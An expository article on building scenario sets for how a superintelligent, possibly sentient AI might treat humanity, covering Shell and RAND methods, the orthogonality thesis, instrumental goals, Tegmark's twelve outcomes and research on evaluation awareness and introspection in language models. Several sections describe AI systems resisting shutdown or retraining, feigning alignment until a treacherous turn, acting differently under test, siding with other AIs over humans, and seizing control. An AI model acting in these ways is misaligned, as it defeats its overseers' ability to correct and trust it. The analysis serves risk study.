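# Scenario sets for how self-aware, superintelligent AI might treat humans

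## What a scenario set is and where the methods came from

A scenario set is a small group of deliberately different descriptions of possible futures, meant to be used together. Each scenario describes one future and how it comes about, without claiming that it will happen. People write scenario sets when they have to prepare for something and do not trust any single forecast of it. Writers on AI have made many about how an AI far more capable than humans, and perhaps self-aware, would treat people. The physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve outcomes is a well-known example.

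Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of self-aware, superintelligent AI by 2045 at 50 percent. A government that accepts this estimate has some idea of when the AI might arrive but little idea of how to prepare. A scenario set might describe three worlds. In one, the AI runs most of the economy and keeps people comfortable, but they can no longer overrule it. In another, the AI is indifferent to people and takes over the land and energy they depend on. In a third, a few governments keep the AI obedient and use it against their own citizens. A government could prepare for the first with laws that keep decisions in human hands, for the second with research into what an AI values before anyone gives it power, and for the third with limits on what a state may do with AI.

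*Scenario planning*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes two uses for a scenario set. People who have chosen good early indicators for each scenario can notice sooner which one they are in. They can also look for features common to all the scenarios and base plans on those with more confidence.

Pierre Wack, who ran the planning unit at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell that made scenarios famous, thought better forecasting was the wrong remedy. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are often right because tomorrow usually resembles today, but that they fail when people most need them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economists was that US output would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 percent.

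Those economists at least had decades of data. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* separates that kind of uncertainty from a worse kind, in which the observer does not know how many dice are in play or what counts as winning. Odds stated in such a case describe little more than the beliefs of whoever states them. How a superintelligent AI would treat people seems closer to the second kind, since nobody has ever observed a case. That is a reason to write scenarios, but also to expect that some of them will turn out badly wrong.

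### Superintelligence, self-awareness and sentience

Three terms in this subject are easily confused. Superintelligence means an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Self-awareness, in the functional sense, means that an AI has usable knowledge of what it is, its situation and the effects of its actions, whether or not it feels anything. Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, including pleasure and suffering.

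An AI could have superintelligence, functional self-awareness or the capacity to feel without having the other two. Three versions of a system that operates a national power grid illustrate this. The first is only superintelligent. It outperforms every engineer, lawyer and physicist on any problem people give it, but it works on each problem in isolation, has no information about itself or the effects of its answers, and feels nothing. The second is no better than a trained human operator and also feels nothing, but it is self-aware in the functional sense because its model of the world includes itself. That model includes the facts that it is a piece of software, that engineers are testing it today, and that a hospital will lose power if it opens a certain breaker. The third is a crude controller that, through some accident of construction, suffers whenever the voltage drops. It has no model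 of what it is and can do little about the pain.

This shows only that superintelligence and self-awareness are distinct concepts. A superintelligence that acts in the world over years would very probably learn about itself, because it would plan badly otherwise. A scenario in which an AI has great power but no self-awareness should therefore include an explanation of why.

How the grid system treats the people who rely on it depends on its disposition, meaning how it weighs human interests. It may value those interests, be indifferent to them or oppose them, and none of the three properties determines which. Sentience matters mostly for how people treat the AI. They might owe something to an AI that can suffer, and their treatment of it could affect how it treats them.

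### Exploratory and normative scenarios

Different questions produce different scenarios. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the field, sorts studies by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. A scenario about what can happen is usually called exploratory, and one that starts from a target is called normative.

An exploratory scenario about AI might start with today's companies and their systems, add a sudden jump in ability, and follow the consequences for ordinary people. A normative one might start in 2080, with humans and superintelligent AIs living under laws that protect both, and work back to the decisions that made this possible. The planner Hasan Özbekhan built scenarios backward from the future, according to the history of the field by Futuribles, a French foresight association. In the Hudson Institute's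 version of the distinction, a normative scenario can also start from a future to avoid, so a writer may start with a catastrophe and then ask what sequence of events would lead to it.

The Hudson Institute adds that both directions would, in principle, lead to the same results if an analyst carried them through in full detail. Hardly any analysts do, so the choice of direction affects the results. Readers need to know which kind of scenario they are reading, because if they mistake a normative scenario for an exploratory one, they will take a hoped-for future as something like a prediction.

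### Coherence and plausibility

A scenario is coherent when its parts can all be true together and its story stays consistent over time. It is plausible when there is reason to take it seriously as a possibility, even if it is not probable.

A scenario in which an AI cannot affect the outside world but also governs every country is incoherent, because it contradicts itself. A superintelligence that devotes itself to orchids and keeps all of humanity as gardeners is a coherent scenario, but it is implausible as it stands because there is no particular reason to expect it. Explaining how an AI might come to have such a goal could make the scenario more plausible.

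An implausible scenario can be useful for showing that assumptions which seem acceptable individually are unacceptable in combination. In 1972 Wack and his colleagues at Shell wrote a scenario in which oil stayed plentiful, and nicknamed it "three-miracles". One of the miracles was geological. Every oil province had to hold the reserves that the scenario needed, and Shell's own exploration staff gave each one a 30 percent chance of doing so. If there were, say, five provinces with independent chances, the joint probability would be 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of one percent. The planners showed managers this scenario so that they would see what had to happen for their usual optimism to be justified.

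The opposite error is to keep only scenarios that sound likely. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* calls plausibility a great virtue but warns against stopping at the most plausible or conventional cases, since many real events seem plausible only because they happened. This warning applies even more to superintelligence, which has no history.

### Where the methods came from

Scenario work began with nuclear war, another subject with little history to draw on. After the Second World War, military planners had to think about a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and nobody had ever fought one. Herman Kahn was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of a US Air Force project. According to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, Kahn told brief stories from the late 1940s about how hostile nations might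 use nuclear weapons. The stories served as invented case histories, and Leo Rosten, an acquaintance in the film business, suggested calling them scenarios. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits Kahn with convincing the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable.

Kahn insisted that his scenarios were hypothetical and, Millett reports, had no use for probabilities in them. This conflicts with the usual account of the field, in which a probabilistic school began at RAND and an intuitive one at Shell. *Scenario planning* gives that account, drawing on *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005). Perhaps "probabilistic" describes what the method became better than what Kahn first did with it. Kleiner writes that by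 the mid-1960s the method had turned mechanical, with dozens of possible forecasts, many of them from mainframe computers, and might have died out because it was so complex. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, also blames complexity for the method nearly disappearing from the military before the 1970s.

Shell's planning system covered the next six years and was used to guide managers on how to expand. It assumed that existing trends would continue, but the company's own long-range studies suggested that steady expansion could not. Wack admits that the first scenarios worked poorly. As a first step, his team built a set of four that covered a wide span of futures, each internally consistent. Top managers could not use the set because it laid out the uncertainties without giving them a way to exercise judgement.

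So the planners studied the actors. They sorted the oil-exporting countries by their reserves and by their ability to spend the income usefully, and found that no country had plenty of both. Iran could spend the money but would start to run short of oil, while Saudi Arabia had the oil but would earn more than it could use. Neither had a reason to keep pumping at the rate consumers expected, so a disruption now looked almost certain. Wack uses the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood downstream within days.

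The oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the planners had expected. They had warned that the price of oil, then about $2 a barrel, might reach $10, and by 1975 it was $13, according to Kleiner. Much of the method's reputation rests on this success, which deserves some caution, partly because Wack was describing his own work. Harvard Business Review (2013) is more modest, saying that the planners had foreseen the turmoil "to some extent" and that prediction was never really the point. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Kleiner adds that the company ignored many later warnings from its planners.

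Repeating Shell's success with AI is also difficult because the chief unknown is what a superintelligent AI would want, whereas Shell's planners could work out Iran's goals and use them to predict what it would do.

In France, scenario methods were developed to help with public decisions. Gaston Berger, a philosopher and the official in charge of higher education, began developing what he called *la prospective* in 1955, a study of the future for people who have to act on it. Forecasters at the time projected a single future from the past, and Pierre Massé, the state's planning commissioner, saw Berger's idea as a way out of that determinism. Berger died in 1960. By the end of that decade, DATAR, the state agency for regional planning, had a formal scenario method. Michel Godet later assembled a full set of tools, which he published in a 1985 textbook.

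In UP' Magazine's *Foresight*, Philippe Durance sharply distinguishes a French style, in which the people who will use the scenarios must build them, from an American style, in which an expert delivers pictures of the future to a client. He probably overstates the difference. Wack, who came to Shell's headquarters from its French company, also held that managers had to rebuild their own view of the world, and Andersson (2015) finds largely American ideas of decision science inside the French planning apparatus.

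In AI research, too, interest in these methods followed a disappointment. In 2009 thirteen specialists met to draw up a roadmap to human-level AI (HLAI), a series of milestones along an agreed path, but they agreed on very little. Participants tended to favour the route that suited their own research, and the organisers compared the task to a mountain with many ways up and no telling which was easiest. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) took this as a reason to try scenario methods, which do not need an agreed path. They favoured techniques that link 30 to 50 scenarios in a network, with arrows for cause and effect, whereas a traditional set has between two and eight.

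Their question was how researchers might reach human-level AI. A roadmap of that technical progress could be complete without addressing how such an AI would then behave toward people.

### The order of the work

Anyone who turns to the methods today finds a great many of them. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted eight categories with 23 variations, and Bradfield and colleagues repeat another writer's phrase for the situation, "methodological chaos". Most of the variety lies in how people carry out a few tasks that recur:

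1. Choosing variables: the authors pick the dimensions on which futures differ, such as the AI's disposition, and list the values each dimension can take.
2. Generating scenarios: they produce candidates, whether by writing stories, by branching from one question to the next, or by morphological analysis, which lists every combination of values and removes those that cannot hold together.
3. Testing coherence: they check whether the parts of each candidate can be true at once and whether its events could follow one another.
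4. Judging plausibility: they ask what reason there is to take a coherent candidate seriously.
5. Selecting the set: they keep a few scenarios that differ in ways that matter to the people who will use them, and compare them.

Teams usually go through this process more than once. Shell's planners rebuilt their set twice between 1971 and 1973, and in the last round they rejected as implausible every scenario in which the oil kept flowing, including "three-miracles".

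## The variables that decide how an AI treats people

Scenario writers divide the question of how an AI might treat people into dimensions, because the question is too broad to build scenarios on. Each dimension is a fact that would change the answer, with a short list of possible values. Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid and the engineers decide to replace it. Whether it lets them depends on what it wants, whether it can stop them, whether it knows that it is the thing they mean to replace, and perhaps whether other AIs would take its side.

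Those questions give four dimensions: disposition, power relative to humans, kind of self-awareness, and number of AIs. Other choices are reasonable. A study for a defence ministry might add who owns the AI, and one for a regulator might add takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. "Safe or dangerous" does not work as a dimension, because picking either value already assumes how the AI treats people.

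### Disposition

Disposition needs its own dimension only if an AI's intelligence does not already determine how it weighs human interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence does not determine this. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible and turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. As Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the thesis relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence", which is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are.

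The paperclip AI could do great damage without hating anyone, for reasons the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in 2008. An AI whose only final goal is to compute more digits of pi will compute more of them if nobody switches it off, if nobody gives it a different goal, and if it has more energy and hardware. These conditions would help with almost any other goal too. Writers on AI call them convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would seek them as means. Dung mentions unusual exceptions in which an agent would gain by changing its own final goal. The pi AI might do so if engineers could read its goals and would destroy any AI whose only final goal was to compute pi.

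Indifference is therefore more worrying than it sounds. An indifferent AI has a reason to take the land and energy people need, and to stop them from turning it off, even though it would get no satisfaction from harming them.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, doubts that a need for resources would give an AI much motive to mistreat people. He argues that it could get energy and computing hardware elsewhere, perhaps more easily in outer space, and that even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation. But people conserve land because they care about what lives on it. An AI that gave human interests no weight could take the asteroids and the Earth as well. Van Belle's argument works better for an AI that cares about people slightly, since keeping them comfortable would take very little of a superintelligence's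 resources. If he is right about how little it would take, whether an AI cares about people at all could matter more than how much it cares.

### Whether intelligence brings better morals

Many people expect more intelligent beings to be more moral. In a summary of his paper for the blog New Work in Philosophy, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Aaronson's observation is weak evidence, because scientists had other reasons to dislike a regime that drove so many of their colleagues out of their jobs.

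The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, partly on the basis of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, an AI could not easily become excellent at understanding the world without also becoming sensitive to morality, and removing that sensitivity would damage its general problem-solving. Dung reads Railton as claiming that systems which become superintelligent would acquire moral abilities by default. Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

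Dung replies that having an ability doesn't give an AI a motive to use it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and answer every question about right and wrong correctly, without wanting to act on the answers. It could also have the skill to reconsider its goals. But if its only goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to change that goal, because it can see that an AI with a different goal would make fewer of them.

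People do change their final goals, though, which is a problem for the reply. Dung answers that the right comparison is with basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not entirely convincing, because hunger strikers overrule the drive for food on moral grounds, even if they still feel it. His second answer seems better. Humans and AI systems are very different, and an AI's final goals may come from a process that has nothing to do with its reasoning, even if human goals do not.

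A more ambitious argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent mind can know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

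Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgement motivates only people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might be neither, but Dung grants the strong version to see whether the argument works even then. He imagines a professor of moral philosophy who knows the subject thoroughly and is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's statements about what one ought to do are genuine moral judgements. An AI might likewise declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the AI any less dangerous.

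Dung adds some evidence from how developers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much as possible of a reward that its developers define. They can define the reward in many ways, and the system can become very good at collecting it in each case. Some game-playing systems have learned to get the best score by skillfully moving in circles forever. So, at least in games, a system's skill does not determine its goal. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of difficult real-world tasks with just any reward. If only some rewards would work, intelligence would limit which goals a system could have.

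Dung's argument shows that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, but not that one is likely, and Railton's mechanism could still make decent goals the usual result. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, are more pessimistic. They consider three ways in which intelligence might improve an AI's behaviour: the AI might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it. The possibility of bad goals is enough to treat disposition and intelligence as separate variables, so a scenario writer should not infer an AI's disposition from its intelligence.

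### Whether sentience brings better morals

An AI's ability to feel may matter more than its intelligence in how it treats people. An AI that can suffer might understand what is bad about suffering in a way that an unfeeling one never would. Van Belle, of the University of Cape Town, asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge humanity, drawing analogies from how humans think about animals and extraterrestrials. He proposes eight principles that such an AI might hold and gives each a confidence level.

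| Principle | What the AI would do | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" (recursion and reciprocity) | Treat lesser beings as it hopes its own, more advanced successor will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Become more compassionate, fair and forgiving as it becomes more sentient | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | Draw finer moral distinctions, and judge individual people separately from humanity | High |
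| Increasing variance | Differ from other AIs in its morals more than humans differ from each other, for better or worse | High |
| Insurance | Protect other species in case they have qualities that it could not replace | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings whose sentience is lower than its own or uncertain | High |
| Preference for bloodline | Favour its human makers as though they were family | Low |
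| Gradualism | Give less sentient species fewer rights and resources than its own kind | High |

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list, and he calls the confidence levels subjective and tentative. He offers them mainly to start a discussion.

The claim that sentience brings better morals is one of two in which Van Belle has low confidence. He notes that power corrupts, and that an AI could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. He has more confidence in his other principles, but not all of them favour people. His example of precaution is British law, which protects lobsters and octopuses as possibly sentient. People in Britain still eat them, which gradualism would permit. An AI that held both principles might treat humans about as well as humans treat lobsters. Recurprocity gives an AI a selfish reason to treat people well only if its conduct toward them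 affects how its successor will behave, and Van Belle does not explain why it would.

If the variance principle is true, sentient AIs could be much kinder or much crueller than any human. So a scenario writer can use the list to find reasons an AI might value people, but can't assume from it that a sentient AI would.

### Power relative to humans

An AI's goals matter less if people can switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Power deserves a separate dimension because it does not simply follow from intelligence. Dung notes that an AI that is not superintelligent might still overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important fields. A superintelligence that can only answer questions in a sealed laboratory might have little power until it persuades somebody to let it out.

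A simple way to divide this dimension is by whether people can still stop the AI, meaning shut it down, replace it or change it even if it resists. This affects how bad a mistake can become. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls harm "catastrophic" if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity can recover, and "existential" if humanity can never fully recover. It counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as existential. A hostile AI that people can stop might still kill millions before they do, but the survivors could rebuild. If nobody can stop an AI, even a well-meaning one, its errors last as long as it allows.

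Even without a struggle, people could lose the ability to stop an AI. Grey and Segerie describe enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. In a scenario, a country counts as unable to stop its AI if it has a switch that turns off the AI running its hospitals, banks and water supply but can't use the switch because too many people would die.

Power also affects what people can find out about disposition. As long as people can shut down an AI for behaving badly, it has a reason to behave well whatever its aims. An AI that values people, one that is indifferent to them and one that hates them might all act alike. Grey and Segerie use the term "treacherous turn" for a system that appears to share its developers' aims during training but shows different priorities once it is capable enough. A government that has watched its AI behave well for ten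 years may therefore know less about the AI's disposition than it thinks.

### What self-knowledge changes, and what feeling might change

A treacherous turn requires an AI to know something about its own position. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides functional awareness into metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness (knowing one's identity and limits), social awareness (modelling other agents) and situational awareness. The paper leaves consciousness aside because nobody has a convincing test for it.

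Functional self-knowledge lets an AI predict what will happen to it. The grid AI may know that engineers test new software on Tuesdays, that a bad result leads to retraining, and that a retrained version of itself would have other goals. It can then behave differently on Tuesdays. If its model of the world did not include itself, it could not plan around its own shutdown, even if its goal was to keep the power on. An AI can therefore pursue the instrumental goals of staying on and keeping its aims only when it knows enough about itself. It does not need feelings to do this, since an AI computing digits of pi could calmly resist shutdown because shutdown would stop the computation.

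A sentient AI might have interests of its own. If deletion or endless dull work hurts it, people can wrong it, so a scenario has to cover how people treat the AI as well as how it treats them. Van Belle raises the possibility that AIs feel anguish about termination, and that an AI becomes more likely to be sentient and anxious the longer it runs. He considers keeping an AI running from one user to the next, but notes that its memories would then contain earlier users' private conversations.

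A sentient AI might also bear grudges. If it remembered a thousand painful retrainings, it could want the people responsible to suffer. An unfeeling AI would want this only if it had somehow acquired that goal. Van Belle thinks revenge is a very human idea that achieves nothing, and doubts that a superintelligence would seek it. He may be right, but humans still seek revenge even though it achieves little for them.

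Feeling could also make sympathy possible, since a being that feels pain has a reason to recognise it in others. But humans' ability to feel pain has not stopped them from inflicting it.

### Experiments on what present models know about themselves

Researchers can already study some functional self-knowledge in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some study whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. About a third showed the AI acting as an agent, mostly on programming tasks. They gave each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

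They summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. An earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 records and nine models, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

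A model's score depends on which questions the researchers ask and which AI produced the records of real use. The choice of AI accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores, because all the judges tended to take records produced by Claude models for real use. Because the researchers asked each model directly, they treat its score as an upper limit on what it would notice unasked. They also assume that the models answered honestly.

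There is also some evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 20 percent of the time early in training and 80 percent by the end. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. This awareness also seems to affect behaviour. Li and colleagues report that when several teams strengthened or removed the internal patterns linked to it, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is a weaker form of what the grid AI does on Tuesdays, and it can happen without any plan to deceive.

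Researchers have also studied whether models have any knowledge of their own internal states. Conversation cannot settle this, because models learn from human writing about inner life and can imitate it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic therefore changed the internal states directly and tested whether the models could detect the change. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a word and subtracted the average for other words to isolate a pattern for that concept. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

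Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when the injection had the right strength and came about two thirds of the way through the network. To succeed, it had to report an injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not infer the injection from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. It apparently used its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant what it said. An AI with a reliable version of this ability might notice when its overseers tamper with it.

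Other teams have found that the ability depends heavily on circumstances. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller open model that almost always denied any injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to a late stage of training, when developers train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that stage, the open model Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, with false alarms in 7.3 percent of trials.

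Researchers still disagree about whether this is really introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably name it. The models tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. A model that monitors its own states for interference should not report this as an injection. Two open models that had done well at Lindsey's task, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often did. When Singh and colleagues offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models seem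 to detect that something is odd, but not where it comes from. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

Studies that don't use injection also disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed. It describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, by Song and colleagues, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to act.

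This dispute may matter less for scenarios about how an AI treats people than for psychology, because an AI that only notices that something is wrong could still become suspicious and change its behaviour.

None of these experiments measures feeling, and Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside. Claude Opus 4.1 described emotional reactions after some injections, but the experiment could not check whether it felt anything. A car that warns its driver about low oil also has accurate information about its own state, and that isn't evidence that the car feels anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* raises the possibility that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and reports that models trained to affirm them instead detected far more injections. If training can change a model's reports about itself that much, neither a complaint of pain nor a denial of it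 is strong evidence about whether the model feels pain.

### One AI or many

Van Belle thinks it is too early to tell whether there will be one global superintelligence, many AIs with similar minds, or a large population of very different ones. The number matters because a single AI's disposition would determine how everyone is treated, whereas among many AIs, a friendly one might protect people from a hostile one, or the two might fight over the territory where people live.

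Competition can also harm people even when no AI wishes them ill. Grey and Segerie point out that some risks come from how AI fits into economies and institutions, and do not require any single system to behave badly. If twenty AIs ran rival companies and all cared about people to some extent, those that spent money on human comfort would grow more slowly than the others, and after some decades the most frugal would own nearly everything.

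The AIs might instead take each other's side. Van Belle describes a "brotherhood" mentality, citing a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues as showing that current models seem to prioritize preserving other AI models over following human preferences. One study of present systems is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that many AIs would keep each other in check.

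Counting AIs is harder than counting people because a company can run a million copies of one model. Copies count as separate AIs here if they can pursue different goals and obstruct each other, so a million copies that pursue one plan count as a single AI.

### A small example with four variables

These four dimensions, with two or three values each, make an example small enough to work through by hand:

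| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Power | Humans can stop it; humans cannot stop it |
| Disposition | Values human interests; is indifferent to them; is hostile to them |
| Self-awareness | Functional only; functional with sentience |
| Number | One; many |

Every AI in the example is superintelligent and has functional self-awareness. "Humans can stop it" means that they can do so without unbearable losses. An AI values human interests if it gives them some weight for their own sake, and it is hostile if it wants people to be worse off. An AI that harms people while pursuing something else counts as indifferent, however terrible the harm. If there are many AIs, the values for power, disposition and self-awareness describe the group as a whole.

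The table is crude in places. It has no proper place for a population in which half the AIs love people and half hate them. It also doesn't record who gives the orders, so an AI that obeys a few governments and cares only about what their leaders want would have to count as indifferent to people in general, although it does care what some people want.

Taking one choice from each row gives a configuration, which is the outline of a scenario. There are 24 configurations. The paperclip AI is a single, indifferent AI that has only functional self-awareness and that humans cannot stop. If it could also feel, it might suffer when it ran out of wire and still not care whether people suffered. Another configuration has many sentient AIs that value human interests and that humans can stop. People would have little to fear from these AIs, but someone would have to decide whether a company may delete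 ten thousand of them at the end of the working day.

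## Named lists of outcomes and four-quadrant grids

The simplest way to make a scenario set is to list the relationships that people and AI might end up in, without first choosing dimensions to sort them by. A writer imagines an AI as a ruler, a slave, a zookeeper or an heir, and describes life in each case. Such a list is easy to remember, but readers can't tell from it which outcomes the writer overlooked or why it has the number of items it does.

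### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes twelve outcomes that might follow the race to build human-level AI. Tegmark considers it a mistake to ask what will happen instead of what should happen, because people can influence a technology they are building themselves. He wants readers to use the list to choose a future, so it is partly normative. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly defines each outcome. The outcomes fall into three groups, depending on whether superintelligence coexists with humans, replaces them or is never built.

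Humans and superintelligence coexist in six of the twelve scenarios. In the libertarian utopia, they share the Earth with cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds copied into software), and everyone respects private property. The Earth has machine zones full of factories and computers, human-only zones that ban machines of human-level intelligence, and mixed zones. The AIs are vastly richer than any person. Land is the only thing they want to buy from humans, so most landowners in the mixed zones have sold a little of it for a permanent income.

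The benevolent dictator is a single AI that runs society by strict rules, and most people are glad it does. Nobody is poor or ill. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch, sedate or execute them. People choose among sectors devoted to art, learning, religion, parties or computer games. Those who break the rules go to a prison sector for retraining, unless the AI kills them at once. The protector god is about as powerful, but it hides. It makes people happier only in ways that leave them feeling in control, and many doubt that it exists. The zookeeper keeps some humans alive, who feel like caged animals.

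Two other AIs in this group have narrower roles. The enslaved god is a superintelligence that people confine and use to produce technology and wealth, with good or bad results depending on who controls it. The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. People in its world have plenty of robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technology never advances much further.

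AI replaces humanity in two outcomes. In the conquerors outcome, AIs decide that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and get rid of them by a method humans don't understand. In the descendants outcome, AIs give people a graceful exit, and the last humans regard the AIs as worthy children and feel proud of them.

Superintelligence never arrives in the remaining four scenarios. In the egalitarian utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads have abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income, and according to a summary by Innovation Vista, nobody has an incentive to build a superintelligence. In the "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state bans the research that would lead to one. In reversion, people return to living like the Amish. In self-destruction, they wipe themselves out first, perhaps with nuclear or biological weapons.

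### What separates the outcomes

Tegmark opens the chapter with seven questions about the future that readers want. Three of them make useful tests of the list: whether there is superintelligence, whether humans still exist, and whether humans or machines are in control. The short definitions suggest these answers:

| Outcome | Superintelligence? | Humans? | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | AI |
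| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Humans |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans |
| 1984 | No | Yes | Humans |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

The twelve outcomes produce only six different rows of answers to the questions. The gatekeeper, the enslaved god and self-destruction are the only outcomes whose rows no other outcome shares. The conquerors and the descendants have the same answers, as do the dictator and the zookeeper.

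Those pairs differ mostly in how people feel. The dictator's subjects approve of their situation and the zookeeper's captives do not, although Tegmark describes the dictator's Earth as a highly enriched zoo. A persuasive superintelligence could perhaps turn one outcome into the other without changing people's physical conditions. Similarly, an AI that wanted humanity gone and preferred to avoid trouble would have a reason to make the last generation proud of it. If a scenario relies on people's approval, its author should explain how they came to approve and what would happen if they stopped.

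Another of the seven questions, whether the AIs should be conscious, applies throughout the list. The short definitions don't specify whether they are. If the enslaved god can suffer, the people who benefit from it are slaveholders in a fairly literal sense, and no conscious being inherits the world from humanity if the descendants feel nothing.

Even with only two possible answers each, the seven questions would give 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Tegmark picked his twelve outcomes by judgement, to span the range of possibilities.

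### What people want and what would be good for them

Tegmark also asked readers in a survey whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, and which of the twelve outcomes they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people.

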